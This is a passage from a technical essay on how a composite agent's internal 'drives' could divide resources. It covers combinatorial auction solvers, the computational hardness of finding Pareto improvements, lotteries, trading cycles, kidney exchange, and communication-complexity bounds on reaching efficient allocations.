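| Reject abcd, accept bc | 7 | 14 | Adding ad gives 14, the new best |
| Reject abcd and bc, accept b | 5 | 15 | Split on ad |
| As above, accept ad | 12 | 12 | Discard |
| As above, reject ad | 5 | 13.7 | Discard |
| Reject abcd, bc and b | 0 | 12.5 | Discard |

The solver finds the best division early and spends the rest of the search proving that no other division is better. It never calculates the value of 13 for the division into acd and b, because the bound of 13.7 already rules out the whole case that contains it.

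Modern solvers get a tighter bound by temporarily letting drives accept fractions of offers. The problem then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the four-item example, this bound is 14, so a solver that uses it doesn't need to split. We can check the bound by hand by assigning 3 to a, 5 to b, 2 to c and 4 to d. No offer is worth more than the sum of its items' numbers, so offers that don't overlap are worth at most 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 14 in total.

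The linear program's bound isn't always this tight. Suppose three drives each offer 2 for a different pair of items: ab, bc and ac. Any two of these pairs share an item, so only one offer can be accepted and the best total is 2. The linear program can accept half of each offer and reach 3, so the solver has to split the problem into cases to close the gap.

CABOB (Combinatorial Auction Branch on Bids), which Sandholm and his colleagues introduced in 2001, adds several ways to shrink the search. In each case, it does the following:

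1. It draws a graph in which each remaining offer is a point, and a line joins two offers that share an item.
2. If the graph falls into separate pieces, it solves each piece independently.
3. It solves the linear program, discards the case if the bound is too low, and stops splitting if the answer is already in whole numbers.
4. Otherwise it splits on an offer, preferably one whose removal would break the graph apart.

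The order of splitting greatly affects running time. In Sandholm's experiments, CABOB ran over a hundred times faster with the best rules for choosing the next offer than with the worst.

A search that branches on whether to accept each offer ends in at most (n/k + 1)^k cases, where n is the number of offers and k is the number of items divided by the size of the smallest offer, rounded down. For 100 offers on twenty items, if the smallest offer covers five items, k is 4 and the limit is 26^4, or 456,976 cases, compared with 2^100 possible sets of offers.

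If each drive can have only one of its offers accepted, there are fewer combinations to consider. Sandholm reports that such constraints still usually slow solvers down, because the upper bounds become looser and the solver can rule out fewer combinations without checking them.

### Are the hard cases rare?

Many auction researchers don't consider NP-hardness a serious obstacle. Sandholm wrote in the mid-2000s that search algorithms were already solving basically all real-world winner determination problems. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, call the problem "generally a routine task" for modern integer programming solvers.

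Prasad and colleagues timed Gurobi, a commercial solver, as it calculated the payments in a standard auction design. This requires solving winner determination once with all the bidders and again with individual bidders left out, so their times cover several solves. They generated offers with the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a program that imitates possible applications. In the preprint *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kang (2026) timed Gurobi on single problems from one of the CATS distributions.

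| Test | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandholm, easier distributions | Hundreds or thousands of items, tens of thousands of offers | Seconds |
| Sandholm, five random items per offer, every offer worth 1 | Tens of items, hundreds of offers | About a minute |
| Kang | 512 items, 2,000 offers | 4.5 seconds |
| Prasad and colleagues | 64 or 128 items, 250 or 500 offers | 2.7 seconds on average (geometric mean), 608.5 seconds at worst |
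| Prasad and colleagues, with larger cases included | 64 or 128 items, up to 1,000 offers | 19,545 seconds at worst |

In Prasad and colleagues' smaller tests, the slowest case took about 225 times as long as the average. Once they included cases with 1,000 offers, the slowest took more than five hours. They drew these cases at random without looking for difficult ones, so although hard cases are uncommon in this test suite, an agent with many such problems to solve could still encounter one.

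In Sandholm's hard distribution, every offer has the same value and covers five items chosen at random, so no offer stands out as better and the offers overlap without any pattern. His experiments suggest that when each offer covers a large share of the items, the linear program's solution accepts small fractions of many offers, which gives little guidance on which to accept in full. An agent would face a similar problem if its drives had many projects of similar worth, each needing several unrelated resources. An agent whose projects mostly need neighbouring hours would probably have an easier problem.

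Dividing twenty hours among three drives is a small problem compared with any of these tests. If the drives could run a solver like Gurobi on a list of their offers, they would usually have the best division within a second or so. The search becomes slow when the drives are dividing hundreds or thousands of interacting items, as they might if they planned a year instead of a day. These run times also leave out the work of stating the values, since every solver starts with a finished list of offers. The tests use synthetic auctions, so we can't tell from them how often a real agent's drives would produce hard cases.

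A bounded agent might also use a quick rule and do a slower search only when the rule fails. Kang tested this idea with a rule that accepts offers in order of value, highest first. The rule came within about 1% of the best total on ordinary random cases, but failed on cases Kang designed to defeat it. In a typical one, accepting an offer worth 100 rules out three offers worth 40 each, so the rule gets 100 instead of 120. In the worst group of these cases, which had two large offers and five small ones, the rule lost 59% of the best total.

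Kang then trained a small neural network to predict, in under a millisecond, how far the rule would fall short. It identified hard cases with 94.7% accuracy. An agent with a similar warning signal could use little computation for its searches most of the time. But Kang designed both the traps and the features the network uses to recognize them, so the accuracy may be much lower on other kinds of hard case. Kang also trained neural networks to choose the offers directly. On the CATS cases, the best of them fell 45% short of the best total, while Gurobi with a nominal time limit of 10 milliseconds fell 20% short.

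Solvers also often find the best answer long before they can prove that it is the best. *Quadratic unconstrained binary optimization benchmark problems from mixed Hamming packings* (2026) tested Gurobi on 133 packing problems, which have the same basic form as set packing. The test replaced the constraints with penalties in the quantity to be maximized, which makes the problems harder for an exact solver. Given an hour per problem, Gurobi found a best solution to all 133 but proved that it was best for only 40. On the other 93, the median gap between its solution and its upper bound was 814%. Drives in the same position would already have the best deal but could not rule out a much better one.

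## Is it easier to find some improvement than the best one?

A composite agent can improve without finding the best deal, because any Pareto improvement passes the veto rule. An agent short of computation might therefore look for any improvement rather than the one with the highest total value. To see whether this saves work, suppose three drives hold five items and have additive values. The numbers come from *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* by Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016).

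| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to drive 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Worth to drive 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Worth to drive 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Drive 1 starts with items 2 and 4, drive 2 with item 1, and drive 3 with items 3 and 5. There are 243 ways to divide the items, including these four:

| Division | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 | Total |
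|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Drive 1 swaps item 4 for drive 3's item 3 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Drive 1 gets item 1, drive 2 gets items 2, 3 and 5, drive 3 gets item 4 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 33 |
| Each item goes to the drive that values it most | 28 | 4 | 6 | 38 |

Checking a proposed deal is quick because it only requires adding up what each drive would get and comparing that with what it has now. No drive would be worse off under the divisions worth 31 and 33, but the one worth 38 fails because drive 2 would drop from 10 to 4.

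The division with the highest total is also quick to find, because the values are additive. With side payments, the drives could carry it out, since drive 1 gains 18 and can pay drive 2 the 6 it loses. Without side payments, they have to search for a division that leaves no drive worse off, and the highest total they can reach is 33.

### Paying with indivisible items

Finding any improvement can be hard even for two drives with additive values. Suppose drive A holds one large item, worth 8.5 to A and 9.5 to B. Drive B holds six small items, worth 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 to both drives. There are no side payments.

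If A keeps the large item, B can only give items away and get nothing in return, so any deal that helps must give B the large item in exchange for some of the small ones. Let s be the total value of the small items A receives.

- A gives up 8.5 and gets s, so it accepts only if s ≥ 8.5.
- B gives up s and gets 9.5, so it accepts only if s ≤ 9.5.

The small items have whole-number values, so s must be exactly 9. The question is therefore whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 do.

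This is the knapsack problem from the last section, also called subset sum. Any subset-sum problem with positive whole numbers and a target T becomes a trade of this kind if A's item is worth T − ½ to A and T + ½ to B. A method that quickly found a Pareto improvement whenever one existed would therefore also solve subset sum quickly, and subset sum is NP-hard. The number of subsets grows from 64 with six small items to about 10^18 with sixty.

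Finding some improvement is harder here than finding the highest total. B values the large item more, so B should have it, and any side payment between 8.5 and 9.5 would make the trade benefit both sides. The only difficulty is finding indivisible items that add up to a payment in that range.

### Testing for Pareto optimality

Aziz and colleagues use almost the same trade to prove that testing whether a division is Pareto-optimal is hard with two drives, even if both rank the items in the same order. De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues had already proved the general result, for any number of drives with additive values, in *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division* (2009). The test is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem where a "no" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a better division, and de Keijzer noted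 in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (2008) that it is easy to confirm that a given division improves on the current one.

If NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers believe, there is in general no quickly checkable proof that no improvements remain. When drives stop finding deals, they may therefore be unable to tell whether there are none left or they just haven't found the next one.

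The difficulty comes from the drives' existing holdings. Without these, the drives could choose the division with the highest total value, which is always Pareto-optimal. If drives can veto a division, it must also be individually rational, meaning that no drive gets less than it already has. Aziz and colleagues show that finding a division that is both Pareto-optimal and individually rational is at least as hard as testing for Pareto optimality. If a fast method existed, the drives could run it on their current division, which would be Pareto-optimal exactly when no drive gained.

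If a division must be Pareto optimal and also leave no drive preferring another's share to its own, there may be no quick way to check even a proposed answer, because the check includes a test for Pareto optimality. De Keijzer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a division exists is complete for a class one level above NP.

### Few drives and small numbers

Aziz and colleagues, and more recently Bu and Tao (2026) in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, worked out which restrictions make it easy to decide whether a Pareto improvement exists. All the cases below assume additive values and no side payments.

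| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Each drive can hold only one item | Linear time |
| Each drive starts with two items, any number of drives | NP-complete |
| Each item has one of two values, the same two for every drive | Polynomial |
| Each item is worth 0, 1 or 2, any number of drives | NP-complete |
| A drive values each item above all the items it likes less put together | Linear time |
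| Two drives, any values | NP-complete |
| A fixed number of drives, small whole numbers | Polynomial |

Like the knapsack problem, two-drive problems are hard only when the numbers are large. Sixty small items worth up to 34 each have at most 2,041 different totals, and listing the ones B can reach takes about 122,000 steps. If the drives value the items differently, each entry in the list has to record a total for every drive, so the list grows exponentially with the number of drives. With totals of up to 1,000, two drives need at most about a million entries, but five may need 10^15.

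Drives that assign large values to items can round those values before searching for a deal. Suppose two drives value sixty items at up to 1,000,000 each and round every value to the nearest 1,000. Rounding changes each drive's gain from any deal by at most 30,000. If the drives search for a deal that gives each of them more than 30,000 in rounded values, neither can lose by it, and they will find one whenever some deal gives each more than 60,000 in the original values. They can miss a deal that is excellent for one drive and barely worthwhile for the other.

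Rounding doesn't help when there are many drives, because the values can already be small. In one of Bu and Tao's constructions, no item is worth more than 3 to any drive. Some drives hold items worth 1 each and would trade three of them for an item worth 3. Other drives hold an item worth 3 and would trade it for three items worth 1 each, but only for certain ones. If a set of these exchanges fits together exactly, one drive gains one point and the others break even.

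Finding a beneficial set of trades here means finding two groups of drives in which each drive trades with exactly three members of the other group. Deciding whether such groups exist is NP-complete. The smallest possible improvement involves eight drives, and no part of it is worthwhile for a smaller group. An agent with two or three drives never faces this problem, but one with hundreds might.

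### What lotteries change

A and B can avoid the subset-sum search by agreeing to a lottery. B takes the large item and hands over the item worth 12 with probability 3/4. A then gets an expected 9 for an item it values at 8.5, and B gives up an expected 9 for an item it values at 9.5. Lotteries also allow deals that would otherwise be impossible. If B held only the items worth 12 and 34, no selection would add up to 9, but the same lottery would still work.

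With additive values, a drive's expected value depends only on its chance of getting each item, so the whole problem becomes a linear program. Let x(i, j) be the chance that drive i gets item j, and v(i, j) what the item is worth to it. The drives maximize the sum of v(i, j) × x(i, j) under these constraints:

- For each item, the chances add up to 1.
- Each drive's expected value is at least what it holds now.

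If the maximum is higher than the current total, the solution is a Pareto improvement. Otherwise, no Pareto improvement exists, even with lotteries. A computer can solve this program in polynomial time for any number of drives.

For the three drives with five items, the best solution gives item 2 to drive 1, items 3 and 5 to drive 2, and item 4 to drive 3. Item 1 goes to drive 1 with probability 0.7 and to drive 2 with probability 0.3. The drives' expected values are 19.2, 10 and 6, for a total of 35.2 instead of 33. But in seven draws out of ten, drive 2 ends up with items worth 7 instead of the 10 it started with. It must therefore give up its veto before the draw, as David does in the pizza contract.

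The lottery also makes the drives more like a single maximizer. Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* that a solution to a problem of this form is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some positively weighted sum of the drives' utilities. In the example, the weights are 1, 1.6 and 1. Item 1 then has a weighted value of 16 for both drive 1 (1 × 16) and drive 2 (1.6 × 10), so either may have it. Every other item goes to the drive with the highest weighted value for it.

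Van Rossum and Dollevoet also found that if each drive can receive only one item, a lottery can't improve on a division that is already Pareto-optimal. They found too that if the agent wants the best Pareto-optimal solution by some further measure, such as lowest cost, deciding whether one reaches a given score is NP-complete.

Lotteries may not help when values are complementary, because a drive then cares about its chance of getting several items together. Another of Bu and Tao's constructions has two drives and a list of yes/no questions, each with a "yes" item and a "no" item. Drive 2 starts with all the items and gets 1 point for each question on which it has at least one item. Drive 1 gets 1 point if it has at least one item for every question and its answers satisfy a list of conditions, such as "yes to the first, or no to the second, or yes to the fifth", and 0 otherwise.

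Drive 2 already has its maximum score, so it will accept a lottery only if it keeps an item for every question in every outcome. Drive 1 then holds at most one answer to each question, and it can gain only if some set of answers meets all the conditions. Finding such a set is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Side payments don't help either, because any division that lowers drive 2's score by a point raises drive 1's by at most a point.

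### Swapping in cycles

If each drive holds one item and can use only one, finding improvements is easy without lotteries or side payments. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a method in 1974, which they credited to David Gale, called top trading cycles:

1. Each drive points to the drive that holds the item it likes best, which may be itself.
2. Starting from any drive, follow the pointers until they return to a drive already passed. This closes a cycle.
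3. Each drive in the cycle takes the item it pointed to and leaves.
4. The remaining drives start again with the remaining items.

If no drive is indifferent between two items, the result is Pareto-optimal and leaves no drive worse off. Every round removes at least one drive, so a thousand drives need at most a thousand rounds.

The problem changes if cycles must be short, as in kidney exchange. Each participant is a patient paired with a willing donor whose kidney doesn't suit that patient. In a cycle of three pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient. Cycles are kept short because hospitals usually do all of a cycle's operations at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

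Finding one beneficial cycle is still easy. A pool of 200 pairs has at most 2,626,800 possible three-way cycles, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. But cycles that share a pair conflict, so carrying out the first one found may rule out two others. Finding the set of cycles that gives the most transplants is a case of winner determination, where each cycle is a bid on the pairs it includes. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if cycles are limited to two pairs or can have any length, but it is NP-hard if the limit is three. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) cites a 2007 proof of this hardness result by Abraham and colleagues. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) adds that even good approximations are hard to find, so working exchanges rely on integer programming.

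In practice the solvers work well. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016) reports that a solver could clear every pool from the United Kingdom's exchange up to October 2014 in under a second. It also calls for faster methods, partly because running times vary between pools and are hard to predict.

Small changes in what participants want can make finding exchanges hard even when trading cycles can be any length. *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (Farina, Dickerson and Sandholm, 2017) lets groups of patients and donors trade on all-or-nothing terms, such as two donated kidneys for one received. Finding the best exchange is then NP-complete even with no limit on cycle length. In *The Temporary Exchange Problem* (2018), agents lend their items, so they also care who receives them. If agents can be indifferent between outcomes, finding any Pareto-optimal allocation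 is NP-hard, even when each agent accepts at most four outcomes.

### Safe Pareto improvements

All of these trades assume that each drive knows what it will get without a deal. Two drives in a standoff may disagree about which offers are improvements because each expects the other to back down. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for such cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies them as a way to reduce conflict between AI systems, describes them as changes to how agents bargain that make every agent better off, whatever their original strategies.

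Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never choose it. But the players can agree in advance to use that concession, along with payments and a lottery, to turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. The −9 becomes −2, the 1 becomes 3, the 3 becomes 4 and the 5 stays the same. Each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so they can expect to make the same choices and do at least as well.

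*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proves that deciding whether one type of safe Pareto improvement exists is NP-complete, even with two players. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding a copy of one game inside another. If the players can also commit to paying each other, as in the standoff example, a linear program can find the best improvement of the type Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider.

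## How much must the drives tell one another?

A solver needs a complete list of what every drive wants. If each drive in a composite agent knows only its own values, the drives have to exchange messages before any of them can work out the best deal. Communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao pioneered in the 1970s, studies the fewest bits (yes/no answers) that parties must exchange, usually in the worst case, to solve a problem whose data are divided among them. This measure does not count computation, so it assumes each drive can work out anything that follows from its own values and the messages so far.

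### One hour and two drives

Segal, in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, uses a small example. Suppose Rest and Curiosity both want the same hour, each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to the drive that values it more. If each drive reports its value, they use two bits each, or four in total. They can manage with two:

1. Curiosity reports "low" if its value is 0 or 1, and "high" if its value is 2 or 3.
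2. After "low", Rest gives up the hour only if its own value is 0. After "high", Rest keeps the hour only if its own value is 3.

These two bits also reveal a price for the hour.

| Curiosity's report | Rest's decision | What the messages imply | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives up the hour | Rest values it at 0 | 0 |
| Low | Keeps the hour | Curiosity values it at 1 or less, Rest at 1 or more | 1 |
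| High | Gives up the hour | Rest values it at 2 or less, Curiosity at 2 or more | 2 |
| High | Keeps the hour | Rest values it at 3 | 3 |

In each row, the drive that gets the hour is willing to buy it at that price, and the other drive is willing to go without. If both drives value the hour at 2, the only price that works is 2. The four possible ties therefore need four different exchanges of messages, but a single bit allows only two.

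Verifying that a division is the best is a different task from finding it. Suppose an outsider who knows every drive's values sends the drives a message proposing a division. Each drive accepts or rejects the message based only on its own values. The message verifies the division if the drives would all accept it only when the division is the best. In the example, "Rest gets the hour at a price of 1" is such a message.

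Verifying never takes more bits than finding, because the outsider could recite the whole exchange the drives would have had, and each drive could check its own part. Any lower limit on the bits needed for verifying therefore also applies to finding. Finding can take many more bits. If the outsider's message takes b bits, the drives could find the division without an outsider by trying every possible message, which takes up to 2^b attempts. Segal reports that for some problems finding does take exponentially more bits than verifying.

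### Prices as proof

In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that no central board could gather all the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy, but that prices summarize enough of it for people to coordinate their decisions. In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, made part of this argument precise. They showed that, in economies with divisible goods where people prefer mixtures to extremes, using market prices takes the fewest numbers to verify that an allocation is Pareto optimal, among all methods that satisfy a continuity condition. For three people and twenty goods, 57 numbers are enough, whereas a full description of one person's preferences could take infinitely many.

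These results don't cover an hour that must go entirely to one drive. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied indivisible items. They gave each party its own list of prices, with a price for every bundle. The prices support a proposed division if they meet two conditions:

- Each drive, choosing for itself at its own prices, would choose what the division gives it.
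- No other division would bring in a higher total at those prices.

Supporting prices prove that a division has the highest total value. Total value is what the drives gain after paying plus what they pay, and no other division makes either part larger at those prices. In the four-item example from the discussion of solvers, prices of 3, 5, 2 and 4 proved that no division could be worth more than 14.

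Nisan and Segal proved that however the drives communicate, if they are certain to reach the best division, their messages contain enough information to construct prices that support it. To see why, suppose the drives have finished communicating and settled on a division. Rest would have sent the same messages under many different lists of values. For each other bundle, take the most that Rest could gain by switching to it under any of those lists, and do the same for Curiosity.

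Each drive's messages depend only on its own values and what it has heard, so the most extreme lists for Rest and Curiosity could occur together. The division must still be the best in that case, so the drives' possible gains from switching to any other division can't add up to more than zero. These possible gains therefore work as prices.

### A price for every bundle

Nisan and Segal show how many prices the drives need by pairing each possible list of values for one drive with a dual list for the other. A bundle's dual value is what the first drive would lose if it held everything and gave that bundle up. Suppose Rest values the morning at 1, the evening at 2 and both at 5. Curiosity's dual values are then 3 for the morning, 4 for the evening and 5 for both, and every division of the day between the two drives is worth 5 in total.

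In a second case, Rest values the morning at 2 instead. The dual values become 3, 3 and 5, and every division is again worth 5. The last two columns of the table mix the two cases.

| Division | Case 1 | Case 2 | Rest from case 2, Curiosity from case 1 | Rest from case 1, Curiosity from case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest has both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rest has morning, Curiosity has evening | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
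| Rest has evening, Curiosity has morning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Curiosity has both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the drives exchanged the same messages in case 1 and case 2. Neither drive could use the messages to distinguish the cases, so they would also exchange those messages in the mixed cases and choose the same division in all four. But in the third column they must give Rest the morning and Curiosity the evening, which is the worst division in the fourth column. The messages must therefore differ between case 1 and case 2.

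The same argument applies to any two lists of values for Rest. Each possible list needs its own exchange, so the messages must carry as much information as a full description of Rest's values. With L items, that takes 2^L − 1 numbers, one for every bundle except the empty one. Thirty items require more than a billion. Two drives need no more than this, because Rest can report its whole list and Curiosity can then choose the best division.

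Settling for a good division instead of the best one doesn't help much. Suppose each of two drives values a bundle at 0 if it has fewer than half the items, at 1 if it has more than half, and at either 0 or 1 if it has exactly half. The best total is then 1 or 2, so to guarantee more than half of it, the drives must find a division worth 2 whenever one exists.

With four hours, there are six possible pairs of hours, each worth 0 or 1. The rest drive could therefore have any of 2^6 = 64 lists of values. Each list needs its own exchange, and telling 64 exchanges apart takes at least six bits. With L items, the drives need at least C(L, L/2) bits, the number of ways to choose half of the items. Nisan and Segal convert this into typing time by assuming a typist enters 200 characters a minute at eight bits each.

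| Items | Numbers needed for the best total | Bits needed to guarantee more than half | Time for a typist | Time at a billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 | 2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 155 million | 67 days | 0.16 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 138 billion | 164 years | 2.3 minutes |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 1.18 × 10^17 | 140 million years | 3.7 years |

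Two drives can guarantee half of the best total with almost no communication. Each reports what all the items together are worth to it, and whichever reports the higher value gets everything. With N drives, the same rule guarantees 1/N of the best total. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing more than that takes at least (ln 2) × e^(L/(2N²)) / N² bits, where L is the number of items.

This formula gives only a weak limit when there are few items. For three drives, it gives less than one bit for twenty hours, about 1.3 million bits for 300 items, and 23 trillion for 600. The limit for two drives still applies to three drives that want more than half, since the third drive might not want anything.

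When there are many drives relative to the number of items, they can guarantee more than 1/N of the best total with little communication. They can do this by using the rule that ranks offers by value divided by the square root of bundle size. In each round, every remaining drive announces its highest-scoring bundle, and the drive with the highest score overall takes its bundle and leaves. Five drives need at most fifteen announcements to divide twenty hours this way. They are guaranteed 22% of the best total, compared with 20% for giving everything to one drive.

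### Confirming that no better deal remains

Each drive can accept or refuse a proposed deal with a single bit. Confirming that no improvement remains can take far more communication.

Suppose two drives must choose one of 1,048,576 plans, and each plan either suits a drive or doesn't. Someone who knows a plan that suits both can name it in 20 bits. But Segal's survey shows that a method guaranteed to find such a plan whenever one exists needs at least 1,048,575 bits. When no plan suits both drives, the messages have to rule out the plans one by one.

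These results measure success by total value, which assumes that drives can compensate one another. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, also considers parties who can't make side payments and can each insist on keeping what they have. He uses weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other arrangement be strictly better for every party. To verify this, a message must identify, for each alternative, a party that doesn't prefer it. For indivisible goods, Segal finds that this takes about as much communication as fully describing the parties' preferences. Drives with vetoes and no side payments therefore face the same difficulty.

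### Values that are easier to communicate

The exponential limits apply when a drive's values could follow any pattern. If the drives know in advance that their values follow a simple pattern, they may need much less communication.

If the items are identical, a drive cares only about how many it gets. Finding the best division of a thousand hours still takes a thousand numbers, but a close approximation takes far less communication. Suppose each of two drives values all the hours together at 1 and rounds its values to the nearest hundredth. Its rounded value can rise at most a hundred times as it gets more hours, and reporting the number of hours at which each rise happens takes about ten bits. Each drive therefore sends about 1,000 bits, and they lose at most 0.02 of total value by rounding. With a million hours, each drive sends about 2,000 bits.

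Different items can also be easy to divide if they are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one item never makes a drive want less of another. One price per item is then enough to verify the best division, so twenty hours need only twenty prices. Nisan and Segal also describe a method that finds this division using communication that grows polynomially.

Diminishing returns, a weaker condition, mean that an extra item is never worth more to a drive that already holds more. Under this condition, two drives with twenty items must still exchange at least 184,755 numbers to be sure of the best total, and at least 184,755 bits to guarantee more than 97.5% of it. The procedure that hands out items one at a time still guarantees half the best total if it takes them in a fixed order. Three drives dividing twenty hours would then report only sixty numbers.

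Later work filled in the range between half and the full total. Two weaker conditions matter here, and both still rule out complementary values:

- Values are fractionally subadditive if a drive could use its items for any one of several projects, where each item adds a fixed amount to each project, and the drive picks the project that gives it the most.
- Values are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

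*Settling the Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Two Subadditive Buyers* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) summarized the known results and settled the subadditive case for two parties. The table shows what two drives could guarantee, as of that year, with communication that grows polynomially in the number of items.

| Values | Best known guarantee | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
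| Any values | 50% | 50% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| Fractionally subadditive | 75% | 75% |
| Diminishing returns | 76% (13/17) | 94% (17/18) |

A good deal can be hard to find even when no drive has complementary values. If two drives have subadditive values, they can't do appreciably better than giving everything to one of them, or assigning each item by a coin flip, unless they exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of items. This holds even if they can use random choices. With many drives, the guaranteed share of the maximum total value is about 63% for fractionally subadditive values, slightly higher for values with diminishing returns, and still 50% for subadditive values.

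The subadditive result concerns very large problems. Ezra and colleagues prove that for m items, a guarantee of 1/2 + 6/log₂(m) takes a number of bits that grows at least as fast as e^√m. The guarantee is above 100% for fewer than 4,096 items and falls below the earlier limit of 75% only above about 17 million items.

### Typical cases

All of these limits concern the worst case, which an agent's drives may rarely meet. Nisan and Segal also showed that for some probability distributions over the drives' values, the drives need exponentially many bits on average to expect more than 1/N of the best total. They don't claim that these distributions are realistic, and the drives' values in them may depend on one another. For two drives with independent values, they prove a weaker result, which rules out methods that use little communication only for shares very close to the full total.

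For other distributions, the drives can do well with almost no communication. Segal's survey describes a case where two drives choose among many plans, and each plan has a small, independent chance of suiting each drive. Suppose there are a trillion plans and that chance is one in a billion. Each drive then likes about a thousand plans, and the chance that any plan suits both is about one in a million. If Rest picks a plan it likes, the agent almost certainly gets the highest possible total, and naming the plan takes only 40 bits.

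In the same example, the drives would need to exchange more than 1,400 bits to have even a 50% chance of finding prices that prove the plan is the best. An agent might therefore nearly always have the best deal but no practical way to prove it. The plan gives nothing to Curiosity, which will agree only if it loses nothing by doing so.

In another of Segal's examples, the drives don't need to communicate at all. Suppose an agent has a hundred drives, each of which gains 1 from some action with probability 0.8, and the action also causes a total loss of 50. About eighty drives will benefit, so the agent will almost always be right to act. To prove that the action was worthwhile, however, it would have to identify fifty drives that gain from it.

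### Honest drives

These limits hold even when every drive reports truthfully and follows the agreed method. If drives might misreport, the extra communication needed depends on the goal. When the goal is the highest total value, each drive can report the value it got from the final division and receive a side payment equal to the sum of the others' reports. Each drive then does best when the total is highest, and the method adds only one number per drive to the communication.

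These payments are very large, so auction designers usually prefer a scheme that also charges each party a fee based on how well the others could have done without it. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that verifying the resulting smaller payments takes no extra communication when there is one unit of each good, but can take significantly more when there are several units.

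For other objectives, honesty can reduce communication much more. Segal describes an expert who knows how to achieve each of many goals and a manager who knows which goal matters. If the manager announces the goal, an honest expert can answer briefly, but an expert with its own preferences could recommend whatever suits it best. The manager can get a truthful answer by keeping the goal secret, but the expert then has to describe nearly everything it knows, which can take exponentially more bits.

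### Drives that share a memory

Communication complexity assumes that each party's information is private, which is reasonable for bidders in an auction. But drives are parts of one agent. If they keep their values in a memory that any of them can read, they don't need to send messages, so the limits on communication don't apply.

Drives that share a memory still have to calculate the best division, which can be NP-hard even when each drive wants only one bundle. Sharing a memory also doesn't shorten their lists of values. If Rest has a separate value for each of a billion bundles, another drive would have to read a billion entries to see them all.

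Rest might instead store a short rule for calculating its values, such as the capped sum in the knapsack example. Rest could then send the rule, and Curiosity could use it to choose the best division. The drives never need to send much more than the shortest description of one drive's values. A short description therefore limits how much they must communicate, but it does not remove the computation needed to find the best division.

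The exponential limits on communication therefore matter only for drives that store an exponential amount of detail. The 155 million bits for thirty items fit in about 19 megabytes, but forty items would need about 17 gigabytes and sixty would need about 15 petabytes. A bounded agent is unlikely to contain a drive with that much arbitrary detail about sixty items.

A drive might also have no list or rule that others could read. Segal notes that parties may have to spend effort to learn their own preferences. If Curiosity can tell what a bundle is worth only by imagining what it would do with the hours in it, Curiosity has to evaluate each bundle that the other drives ask about.

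Some drives may be able to communicate only through a narrow channel. Drives that are active at different times, for example, can pass on only what the agent remembers. Segal describes finding the least traffic that a network link must carry by supposing that everyone on each side of the link already shares all their information. If an agent has two groups of drives joined by one link, the link must carry everything that two separate drives would have to exchange, even if the drives within each group can read one another freely.

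If the link carries 100 bits a second, guaranteeing more than half the best total could take 31 minutes for twenty items and 18 days for thirty. At that rate, a drive whose values take a gigabyte to describe would need about two and a half years to send them.

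## Can the drives get there by small trades?

Drives that lack the resources to search every division, or to describe all their values to one another, could start from what they hold and accept improving deals one at a time. Each deal might involve only two drives and one or two items. However, the drives could run out of small deals while a larger one would still benefit them all.

Suppose drives A, B and C hold items x, y and z respectively and have these values:

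| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 1 (holds it) | 2 | 0 |
| Worth to B | 0 | 1 (holds it) | 2 |
| Worth to C | 2 | 0 | 1 (holds it) |

If A and B swap, A's value rises from 1 to 2 but B's falls from 1 to 0, so B refuses. C refuses to swap with B, and A refuses to swap with C, for the same reason. But if A takes y, B takes z and C takes x, each drive gets a value of 2. There are 27 ways to divide the items, and with additive values this three-way cycle is the only Pareto improvement on the starting division.

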